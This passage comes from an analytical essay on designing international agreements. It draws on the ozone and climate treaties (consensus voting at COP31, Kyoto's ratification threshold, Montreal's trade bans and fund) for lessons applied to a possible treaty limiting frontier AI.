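The largest European producers ignored the example of the 1978 American spray ban for years, but a threat to their exports was harder to ignore. According to a timeline in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, Congress threatened both unilateral cuts and trade bans. But the American government could press others much harder once its own largest producer had stopped resisting.

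The order of events suggests that each cause depended on another. The ozone hole made American regulation more likely, which gave DuPont a reason to support a treaty, and DuPont's support strengthened the American position against the Europeans. One case can't prove this. Science probably mattered more after 1987, as the evidence against CFCs became much firmer. The Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer* reported that by March 1989 EC ministers who had expected to agree on an 85% cut were ready to end CFC use completely.

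### Why the climate talks run on consensus

The 1992 climate convention left its parties to adopt their own rules of procedure. The draft rules at their first meeting, in Berlin in 1995, included one on voting, Rule 42. Governments could not agree on what majority it should require, and Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters insisted on consensus for substantive decisions. The parties have never resolved this, so their annual meeting, the Conference of the Parties (COP), applies all the draft rules except Rule 42. Decisions therefore pass by consensus, which in practice means that no party formally objects.

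A state can use this power without objecting in public. Goodfellow (2026), in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table*, an article from his campaigning newsletter, argues that governments often weaken a text just by threatening to block it. One of his examples is COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, where the draft called for a phase-out of coal power that lacked carbon capture, and the final text called for a "phasedown".

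In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention so that parties could vote as a last resort. Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026) records that governments put the proposal "in abeyance" on the first day of COP31, in November 2026. Tuvalu asked for a working group on voting options, but the first draft of the main decision offered only consultations on how the talks take decisions and described the process as "consensus based".

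### How blocs bargain inside the talks

A small state has the same veto as a large one, but it can't send negotiators to dozens of meetings at once, and it may hesitate to block a deal alone. States in a bloc can divide up the meetings and refuse a deal together. The Alliance of Small Island States campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C years before most large emitters would consider it.

For the Paris conference of 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled the High Ambition Coalition, which brought island states together with the EU and many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States and Brazil joined in the last days. Developing countries usually negotiate as one group against richer ones, so a coalition that included both made it harder for any large emitter to present its resistance as solidarity with poor countries. The coalition asked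 for a reference to 1.5°C and a review of targets every five years, and the Paris Agreement contains both. It is hard to establish how much the coalition influenced this outcome, because it announced itself only in the final week, when much of the text already existed.

### The failure of the Antalya pact

Turkey hosted COP31 in Antalya and shared its leadership with Australia, whose climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. The two countries drafted the "Antalya pact", a general political statement like those that recent conferences have added to their formal business. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, reported that the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and supported more electrification and carbon capture. The draft referred to the 2023 COP28 decision from Dubai as a whole, but did not mention the "transition away from fossil fuels" that all governments had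 accepted there.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, while many developing countries complained that it was weak on climate finance. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 objectors, so it must be counting the EU's 27 members separately. It also notes that governments adopted decisions on many separate items, including help for countries struck by climate disasters, contrary to the common claim that the conference ended with no agreement. Several of these decisions were limited or procedural.

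Third World Network, a group that champions developing countries' positions, blamed the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, wrote that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text named the transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its flaws. They wrote that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries, but blocs containing more than 100 developing countries did not back its demand. In their account, the High Ambition Coalition was much smaller than before, with only the EU and a few island and least developed states. Other island states took the opposite message to the Australian team.

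Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but an eyewitness supports part of it. In The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), the researcher Jen Iris Allan traced the figure of 130 to a letter asking that the outcome include the Dubai commitment. She found that far fewer states objected to the pact itself, and reported that the African Group could have supported it while objecting to parts of it.

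The oil exporters' part in the failure is easier to miss because they did not need to object at the end. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026), Bowen told Australian television that Saudi Arabia had said of the fossil fuel wording that "these words must be out". The wording was removed, and the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, could then say that producers had been willing to accept the text. Anyone who counts only the objections in the hall will blame only the states that refused the last draft and overlook those whose earlier refusals had shaped it.

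How reasonable the EU was depends partly on what it demanded. Asking governments to repeat words they all accepted in 2023 is a modest request. Chatterjee and Kung say that the EU and its allies also wanted the pact to include a roadmap for the transition, which governments had failed to agree on in 2025. That was a bigger demand, and the EU had little to offer in return, since it was also resisting new money for poorer countries.

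Calls for majority voting have grown since Antalya, including one in Eco-Business' *Climate summits need radical reform*. But the objectors made up only about a sixth of the parties, so if the rest had voted for the pact, it would have passed under a three-quarters rule without naming fossil fuels. Voting would take away the islands' veto as well as Saudi Arabia's. A majority also can't make an oil exporter cut production or a rich country pay, and either might leave if outvoted. The strongest case for voting is that states would have to defend their positions openly instead of having words removed in private. Governments can't yet agree on how to take decisions, and the question goes automatically onto the next conference's agenda.

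### Coalitions outside the consensus

Governments that can't get what they want in the UN climate talks have begun to organise alongside them. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, 29 countries signed a letter calling for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, and the press reported that more than 80 supported one, according to Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30*. Saudi Arabia, Russia and others would not accept a roadmap. The Brazilian hosts then announced that they would write two, one on fossil fuels and one on deforestation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*. Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a conference on the transition away from fossil fuels in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* describes the conference as the first of an annual series.

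These efforts had grown by COP31. France and Panama led a group demanding stronger language on fossil fuels, which also included Belgium, Côte d'Ivoire, Spain, Sweden and Vanuatu. Several European governments brought national roadmaps. About 80 countries signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35% of the world's final energy (the energy that reaches users) by 2035. Separately, 30 developing countries are working on a binding treaty to end the expansion of coal, oil and gas.

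None of these groups needs Saudi Arabia's consent, so they can adopt language that could not go into the Antalya pact. But so far they have produced little that is binding. The Fossil Fuel Treaty's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* criticises the European roadmaps as voluntary pledges with almost no new policies. The campaign is promoting its own treaty, but it is right that a roadmap without duties or deadlines gives other states little to rely on.

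Membership matters more for some of these aims than for others. If a group of countries stops producing oil, the price rises and producers outside the group have a reason to pump more. A country that switches its cars and heating to electricity cuts its own use of fuel without needing the agreement of producers such as Saudi Arabia. Some of that benefit can still be lost, because lower demand makes oil cheaper and other countries may then use more of it.

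### Which states a coalition can do without

Before choosing members, founders should ask which states could defeat the aim by staying out, and how soon. Suppose a coalition's members emit 100 units of a pollutant a year and cut this to 50, while outsiders emit 10 units and increase them by 10% a year. The increase in outsiders' emissions will cancel out the whole cut in about nineteen years. The founders can start without the outsiders but have to bring them in well before then.

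In 1987 the EC was too large to leave out of the Montreal Protocol. Most developing countries could have used far more CFCs later, but they used few at the time, so the negotiators could let them join on easier terms. The largest emitters of greenhouse gases can defeat a climate coalition's aim by staying out. A large emitter that joins ten years late still helps, though much of the carbon dioxide it released in the meantime will stay in the air. A coalition to limit frontier AI might not be able to wait that long if a developer outside it could build the dangerous system before then.

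Founders also need a reason to expect that the states outside the coalition will join. Such a state may prefer to free ride, and the longer it does, the larger the industry it would have to give up by joining.

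## Choosing the obligation and when it takes effect

Once governments know who is negotiating, they must decide what each state will promise and what must happen before the promise becomes binding. Ozone and climate agreements have used three kinds of promise. The Montreal Protocol limited how much of certain chemicals a state could make and use. The Kyoto Protocol set an emissions target for each rich country, and under the Paris Agreement every country sets its own.

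### Limits on listed chemicals

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) originally covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to fight fires. It set each limit as a percentage of a state's own 1986 level.

| From | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | No limit |
| January 1992 | 100% | 100% |
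| July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 100% |

A state's factories could exceed these limits by 10% of their 1986 output (15% in the last stage), either to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party. A developing country could put off every step by ten years as long as its use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. The parties could cancel the last cut only by a two-thirds vote, and the states in that majority had to account for at least two-thirds of the parties' total CFC consumption. The halving would therefore go ahead unless its opponents won a vote, whereas in most negotiations the supporters of a cut have to win one.

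The negotiators limited the weighted total of the chemicals instead of limiting each one separately. Each chemical's weight was its power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11. CFC-12 counted as 1.0 and CFC-113 as 0.8. Suppose a state used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, for a total of 14,000 units. To halve this to 7,000, it could give up CFC-113 and keep 7,000 tonnes of CFC-12. If its electronics firms needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, it could keep all 5,000 tonnes and cut CFC-12 to 3,000 tonnes. Each government could start where substitutes were cheapest, and the ozone layer would get the same protection. Halons had weights of 3 to 10 and a separate total, so a state could not make up for extra halons by cutting CFCs.

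Consumption is defined as production plus imports minus exports, so each tonne is counted once, in the country that ends up with it. A state that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 40 has consumed 70. But nobody would have counted exports to a state outside the treaty, so from 1993 exporters could no longer subtract them. If 15 of the 40 tonnes went to such states, the exporter's consumption was 85. The gas inside a finished refrigerator did not count as an import or export, because the country that filled the refrigerator had already counted it.

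### National targets and self-written pledges

Carbon dioxide comes from too many sources to measure at a few factories, so at Kyoto governments set targets for each rich country's total emissions. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a booklet from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), lists the targets as percentages of emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The target was 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan and Canada, 100% for Russia, 108% for Australia and 110% for Iceland. Together, the countries with targets were to cut their emissions by at least 5% in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets.

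As with CFCs, each government could choose which greenhouse gases to cut, because the target covered their weighted total. It could also choose when to cut them, because the target applied to all five years together. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of 92 million tonnes a year could emit 460 million tonnes over the period, so it could make up for high emissions in a cold winter by emitting less later. A country that went over its total could buy unused allowances from another.

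The Montreal Protocol required the same percentage cut from every industrialised country, which left less to negotiate. At Kyoto, governments negotiated each country's target separately. A country that expected its emissions to fall anyway could hold out for a target it would meet without further action, and Russia got such a target.

In the Paris Agreement, governments stopped negotiating each other's targets. Under Article 4, as published on Latvia's legal portal, Likumi.lv, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges that it "intends to achieve". The word "shall" creates a legal duty to have a pledge and to pursue policies aimed at meeting it. Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* calls these binding obligations of conduct. A state breaks the treaty if it submits no pledge, but not if it submits a weak one or tries to meet its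 pledge and fails.

### Whether demanding promises drive states away

A treaty's effect depends on how much of the problem its parties cause and on how much more they do than they would have done anyway. If a treaty covers 90% of world emissions and cuts its parties' emissions by an extra 2%, world emissions fall by 1.8%. If it covers 30% and the extra cut is 10%, they fall further, by 3%. Negotiators usually assume that they have to choose between wide membership and large extra cuts, because states stay away from demanding treaties.

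Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, argued that more demanding treaties do not always attract fewer members, because a treaty can be demanding in several ways. They found that fewer states join when the obligations are specific, but that monitoring and enforcement provisions do not discourage states from joining. They also found that treaties offering assistance attract substantially more members. They concluded that governments do not necessarily need to weaken a global treaty to get more states to join.

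These are correlations, and negotiators consider who will accept a treaty's terms when they choose them. States may tolerate an enforcement clause because they don't expect anyone to use it. The result for specific obligations is easier to believe, since a state that commits to a numerical target can estimate in advance what meeting it will cost.

States can also promise different amounts. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, notes that the few tests comparing treaties at their creation give little support to a trade-off between how many members a treaty has and how much it demands of them. It links this to an argument by the political scientist Michael Gilligan, who expects no trade-off where members can set their policies at different levels. A keen state can then promise a lot without driving out a reluctant one.

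The Montreal Protocol used this freedom sparingly, giving developing countries ten more years before the same cuts applied. The Paris Agreement lets every state choose its own numbers, and nearly every state joined. But states then lose most of their power to bargain over each other's numbers. In the ten-state example, each state acting alone chose to cut nothing. If states set their pledges the same way, the treaty will record what they were going to do anyway, unless criticism from other states or their own voters pushes them further.

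### A framework first and the limits later

Negotiators on both ozone and climate began with a framework convention. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on ozone on 22 March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, just under two and a half years later. They adopted the climate convention in May 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, more than five and a half years later.

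By 1985, the Toronto Group and the European Community had already proposed rival limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and disagreed only on which to adopt. The ozone hole then alarmed the public, and the largest producer of the chemicals changed sides. After that, governments needed only nine months of formal talks to reach an agreement.

The climate convention contained a weak aim, that developed countries should return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The parties first reviewed this aim in Berlin in 1995, decided it was inadequate, and opened talks on binding targets. By then, more than half of the time between the convention and the Kyoto Protocol had passed. The talks took eight sessions of a special working group before the final negotiation in Kyoto. The parties also agreed in Berlin that the talks would add no new commitments for developing countries, so they had decided which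 countries would have targets long before they agreed on the numbers.

Starting with a framework can delay action, because governments have to negotiate and ratify twice, and they can present the framework as an achievement while industry carries on as before. The ozone convention is a poor example of this, because in 1985 the two sides could not agree on limits and would probably have had no treaty without it. The climate convention is a better example, because governments spent three years reviewing its weak aim, although many of them could have predicted the conclusion.

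For AI, the delay could do much more harm. All the developments in AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 have taken less time than passed between the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. A framework would still be useful if governments started negotiating the first protocol alongside it instead of waiting for it to enter into force.

### How many ratifications are enough

Governments are reluctant to bind themselves before their competitors do. A participation threshold addresses this concern because the first state to ratify has no duties until enough others have ratified. In a stag hunt, where each state wants to cooperate only if the others will, the threshold removes most of the risk of going first.

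To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The consumption threshold meant that eleven small countries could not bring the treaty into force on their own. Twelve states had ratified by 17 October 1988. Seven members of the European Community and the Community itself ratified on 16 December, and the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

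The negotiators also set fixed calendar dates for the later cuts, and a state that joined late immediately took on whatever limits then applied to the founders. A government therefore could not give its industry extra time by ratifying slowly.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states ratified it, including rich countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An official UNFCCC table set the shares at 36.1% for the United States and 17.4% for Russia. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the other rich countries had 63.9%, only 8.9 points more than the required 55%. Russia was the only one of them with a share larger than that margin, so it was the only one that could block the treaty by itself. Without Russia, the others had 46.5%.

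Japan's 8.5% was just too little to block the treaty alone, but Japan could have blocked it with almost any partner, such as Canada, which had 3.3%.

If a treaty takes effect only when states with a share T of emissions have joined, and states with a share R have refused, any remaining state with a share above 1 − R − T has a veto of this kind. A high threshold reassures the early members, but it also lets the last few states demand larger concessions, and each refusal strengthens their position further.

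The Paris Agreement also needed 55 states with 55% of emissions to join before it could take effect, but the negotiators counted the emissions of all countries. No state had much more than a fifth of that total, so no single refusal could stop the treaty. It entered into force in November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas Kyoto took more than seven years. Counting all countries' emissions helped, but governments also had little reason to hesitate because they had written their own pledges.

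### What Russia got for ratifying

Some of Russia's gains came before anyone needed its vote. Its target was its 1990 level, and its economy had collapsed since then. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya report in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* that Russia's emissions in 2004 were still 30% below 1990, and that it expected them to be about 25% below by the end of 2012. Based on its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, that left 600 to 700 million tonnes of spare allowances a year, more than Britain emitted in 1990. Critics called these allowances "hot air" because a country that bought them could emit more without any other country emitting less.

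In November 2001, eight months after the American withdrawal, governments capped the credit that each country could claim for carbon absorbed by managed forests. The UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* set Russia's cap at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year, and a separate decision at the same conference raised it to 33 million, or about 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The draft of that decision, in the UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), presents the increase as correcting an error. Russia did not need the credit to meet its target, so the increase could only give it more to sell.

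The same table gave Japan 13 million tonnes and Canada 12 million, but Germany only 1.24 million. Japan's allowance was worth about 4% of its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and it had promised a 6% cut. Canada's was worth nearly 10%, more than its entire promised cut. The official explanation is that governments applied a general formula and then considered national circumstances, including how hard each country would find its target. That may be part of the reason, but the largest allowances went to countries whose ratification the treaty badly needed.

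A trade concession seems to have secured Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Union had been insisting that it first raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels. On 21 May 2004 the EU dropped this demand and backed Russia's entry, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO," President Putin told reporters that day, according to the German broadcaster DW, and he promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005.

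Neither side admitted to a formal bargain. Henry and Sundstrom (2007) interviewed officials, campaigners and economists in Moscow and Washington for *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, and concluded that Putin ratified mainly for the WTO concession and for Russia's image in Europe. The money from selling allowances mattered less because the American withdrawal had removed the largest buyer. Estimates of Russia's possible income fell from $4–35 billion a year to $0.15–2 billion.

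Strategy explains only part of the delay. Putin's chief economic adviser warned that Kyoto would choke Russian growth, and a leading climatologist doubted that human emissions were causing warming. Henry and Sundstrom think Putin wanted to check these claims as well as win concessions, and his control of parliament let him take as long as he liked.

The EU made concessions to get Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, even though Russia had promised no emissions cuts. The threshold for the protocol to take effect was based on 1990 emissions, so Russia's ratification contributed 17.4 percentage points. Negotiators could avoid this problem by basing the threshold on promised cuts instead of past emissions. The concessions were still worthwhile if other countries would otherwise have abandoned their targets, which is plausible because those targets had no legal force until Russia ratified.

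### What an AI agreement could limit

Ozone negotiators could compare chemicals by the damage each does per tonne, because a tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it. AI risk has no such unit, so governments would have to base an obligation on a proxy for the danger.

Training compute is the most common proposal. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The EU's AI Act counts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. An order by President Biden, which his successor revoked, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposals for international agreements mostly set lower limits, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest of these is ten thousand times the lowest, so there is little agreement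 on where the danger begins.

A great advantage of compute is that governments can know how much a developer will use before training starts. The developer needs a very large number of specialised chips, a few companies make most of them, and the training run has to be planned. But people disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also later improvements and the compute a model uses to answer questions.

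A fixed compute limit also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, then after two years a developer could stay under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and still build a model that would once have needed eight times as much. Over a period as long as the one between the climate convention and Kyoto, the factor would be more than 300. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think governments may have to revise such thresholds every couple of months.

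Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would still improve the models. The cap would slow progress and leave more time for safety research. He imagines governments raising the cap in steps as they become able to develop AI safely. Governments would therefore have to take the hardest step first, whereas the Montreal limits started loose and tightened as substitutes arrived.

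A limit on measured capabilities would address the danger more directly. Governments could agree, for example, that nobody may release a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. This rule would not become outdated when training became cheaper. But capabilities are hard to test. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which a small change to a question can change the result and nobody can anticipate every harmful use. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

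A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than making a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts. Such a trial would be far more convincing, but it would take time, and a treaty would have to settle whether the developer could release the model in the meantime. Developers can run these tests only once a model exists, and by then somebody may already be able to steal it.

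The third option is a set of duties, such as testing models before release, letting outsiders audit them and reporting serious incidents. A government can easily check whether a developer filed a report, but not whether it looked hard for problems. These duties go out of date slowly because they don't depend on a number. They have the same weakness as the Paris pledges, since a developer could meet every requirement and still release a dangerous model.

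| Object of the obligation | How well governments can measure it | How soon it dates | How much risk it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Well, and before training | Within months or a few years | The largest models, but only roughly |
| Measured capabilities | Poorly so far, and only after training | Slowly, though the tests need constant renewal | The most, if the tests are good |
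| Testing and reporting duties | Well for the paperwork, poorly for its quality | Slowly | Only what developers or governments then act on |

The options work better together. Governments can use compute to identify the few developers who must run tests, then use the results to decide what those developers may do next. Incident reports can then reveal dangers that the tests missed. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty of roughly this kind, with auditors who could halt a project. The tests are the weakest part, because a power to halt projects is of little use if nobody can agree on what a bad result is. Duties to test and report are therefore the easiest place to begin, and they would produce records that governments could later use to set limits. The Montreal negotiators could write their cuts as percentages of 1986 levels only because states could work out what they had made and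 used that year.

Governments would also need to decide when an AI treaty takes effect. If they weighted ratifications by AI compute, as Kyoto weighted them by emissions, the United States could block the treaty by not ratifying it, because it has most of the world's AI compute. If they counted only the number of states, the treaty could take effect without any country that builds frontier AI. Kyoto's parties waited seven years for the required ratifications. A wait that long would be hard to justify for AI because, according to Finke, a developer has built a frontier data centre in about four months.

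## Trade restrictions and funding as reasons to join

A participation threshold reassures states that want to join a treaty, but it gives states that would rather stay out and enjoy the results no reason to join. The ozone negotiators tried to bring in such states by threatening in 1987 to cut off trade in the controlled chemicals, and by offering in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs of complying.

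### The trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol governs trade with states outside the treaty. The original version, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required each party to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The parties then had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties as well. Within five years, they had to decide whether they could restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. They also promised not to subsidise exports of equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals.

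At first, the Montreal Protocol barred only its developing-country members from exporting ozone-depleting chemicals to countries outside the agreement. The London Amendment of 1990 extended the ban to every member, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

| Date | What parties did about states outside the treaty |
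|---|---|
| January 1990 | Stopped importing CFCs and halons from them |
| January 1993 | Stopped exporting CFCs and halons to them |
| May 1993 | Stopped importing listed products that contained the chemicals |
| November 1993 | Decided not to restrict products merely made with the chemicals |

An outsider could escape the bans if it met the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it. A party could still face bans on chemicals added by an amendment it had not ratified, because it counted as an outsider for those chemicals. This gave governments a reason to ratify amendments, though many were slow to do so. By 1997, 163 states had ratified the protocol but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The current version of UNEP's *Article 4* extends the same bans to hydrofluorocarbons, the coolants that the Kigali Amendment covers.

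Under the Montreal Protocol, members could phase out CFCs over a decade while they looked for substitutes, but a non-member that did not make its own could lose its supply all at once. It had good reason to believe that members would stop exporting to it, because they would lose little by doing so. They already had to cut production, and from 1993 any CFCs they exported to non-members counted towards their own limits. The ban on importing CFCs from non-members protected members' companies from outside competition. It also stopped those companies from moving their CFC factories to a non-member country and shipping the output back. The treaty set the dates for these restrictions, so no government had to propose punishing a particular country.

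The parties rarely needed the bans because so few states stayed out. In 1997 the OECD counted 24 states outside the agreement, most of them newly formed or at war, with a total population of about 120 million. The parties never listed the products containing the chemicals they had added in 1990 and 1992, because they expected to stop using most of those chemicals before a product ban could begin and the main producers had already joined.

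South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is the best-known success of the trade bans. Its CFC factories met 36% of its needs in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the switch to substitutes to cost much more than it would receive in aid. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

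The following year, an expert panel advised the parties not to restrict trade in products made with CFCs. CFCs used to clean electronics left no trace an inspector could detect, and testing other products would have cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified. So South Korea had joined partly to escape a ban that the parties could not have enforced. It had other motives, including the prospect of technical help and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs. Still, the threat seems to have worked because nobody had yet checked whether a ban was practical.

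### How large a penalty has to be

In the ten-state example, cutting emissions costs a state 4 and brings every state 1.5. If all ten cut, each gains a net 11. A state that drops out saves 4 and loses the 1.5 from its own cut, so it ends up with 13.5. A penalty of 2.5 on every outsider removes this advantage and makes full membership stable.

The size of a trade penalty depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's restrictions impose a penalty of 0.6 on an outsider. Three members can impose only 1.8, so a fourth state still prefers to stay out. Five members can impose 3, which is enough to make joining the better choice for a sixth state and every state after it. The coalition can settle at three members or at ten, but not at any size in between. The founders need another way to persuade the first few states, and trade restrictions can then bring in the rest. The OECD noticed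 the same effect in the ozone treaty, where each new party shrank the market that remained open to outsiders.

However, members may not want to carry out the penalty. If one state leaves the coalition of ten, each of the others has already lost 1.5. Suppose each would lose another 0.5 by restricting trade. Doing so is worthwhile only if they see more than a one-in-three chance that it will bring the state back. Even then, each would prefer to let the other eight do it. An outsider that expects its trading partners to reason this way can ignore the threat. The ozone bans largely avoided this problem because members lost so little by imposing them.

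Economists have used ratification dates to study whether states that join a treaty draw in others. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models a treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and joining becomes more worthwhile over time. Ratifications speed up if each new member makes membership more attractive to the rest, as happens under a trade ban, and slow down if new members make free riding more attractive. Wagner used ratification dates for the Montreal Protocol to estimate which effect was present and how strong it was, and ran simulations to explore its causes. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) applies a similar approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, and allows for differences between countries and for states that leave.

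*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 agreements and finds that agreements restricting economic activity tend to gain more amendments and accessions. But governments may include such restrictions mainly in treaties they already care about, and those treaties would probably have grown faster anyway.

The order of events suggests that the ozone treaty's trade bans alone were not enough to get developing countries to join. Governments wrote the bans into the protocol in 1987, but very few developing countries, including Mexico, joined before 1990. Many more joined after the London meeting that year, where rich countries agreed to provide funding.

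### The Multilateral Fund and the ten-year delay

China and India had little reason to fear exclusion, because they could make CFCs themselves and sell them to their own large populations. They also had a strong bargaining position. In 1986 China used about 46,600 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, compared with 364,000 in the United States. If China's use per person had risen to the American level, it would have used about 1.6 million tonnes, more than four times the American total. Both countries made clear that they would join only if they received enough money.

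At the London meeting, governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of keeping to the treaty. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new equipment anyway, and CFC-free equipment costs $3 million, the incremental cost is $1 million. This rule kept the bill down and gave donors and recipients something definite to negotiate over. Rich countries contribute according to the scale that sets their share of the UN's budget, and each can spend up to 20% of its contribution on projects it arranges directly with a developing country.

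Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves spending. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Neither donors nor recipients can therefore set conditions or spend the money over the other group's objections.

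The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the accession of China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors agreed on $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. By November 2023 they had contributed $5 billion in total, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is nearly $1 billion.

These sums are small compared with the benefits that President Reagan's economic advisers estimated in 1987, and growing CFC use in China and India could have cancelled much of those benefits. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that developing countries did not exploit their strong position in the negotiations over payments. Their position may also have been weaker than it looks from these figures, since they needed the ozone layer too and expected multinational companies to abandon CFCs anyway.

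The fund was cheap partly because replacing CFCs was cheap. In 1997 the World Bank, one of the agencies that run the fund's projects, expected to spend $250 million to eliminate more than 50,000 weighted tonnes of use, or less than $5,000 a tonne. But money moved slowly, especially in the early years. Developing countries had wanted the new technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but rich countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions". India worried that it would come to depend on foreign companies for the substitutes.

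The other inducement was the ten-year delay for developing countries. *Who will win the ozone game?* describes this delay as a cause of instability. A country could use the extra years to build an industry it would later refuse to close. Between 1986 and 1994, use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India. But the delay did not break up the treaty, and by 1995, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved programmes had committed to finishing before the 2010 deadline. The fund gave them a reason to hurry by paying for the conversion.

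The delay also split the market for equipment. By 1997 African governments were complaining that imports of used refrigerators would keep their countries dependent on CFCs after the rest of the world had stopped using them. In response, the parties only recommended that governments regulate this trade.

The OECD concluded that the fund brought in China and India, and that the trade bans then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else. This fits the ten-state example, in which trade becomes a strong enough reason to join only after the coalition reaches a certain size. It also explains why neither the money nor the bans would have worked as well alone.

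### A club for countries that price carbon

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a trade penalty to overcome free riding on climate change. Members would agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits. They would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content.

He tested the idea in a 15-region model of the world economy, using four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

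| Minimum carbon price | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves nearly all of them |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

A club that demands too high a carbon price can achieve less. With moderate tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which applied to only a small part of their trade because so few regions had joined.

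Nordhaus illustrated the choice facing the United States if all other high-income countries had joined at a price of $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Net result | 35.5 | −8.6 |

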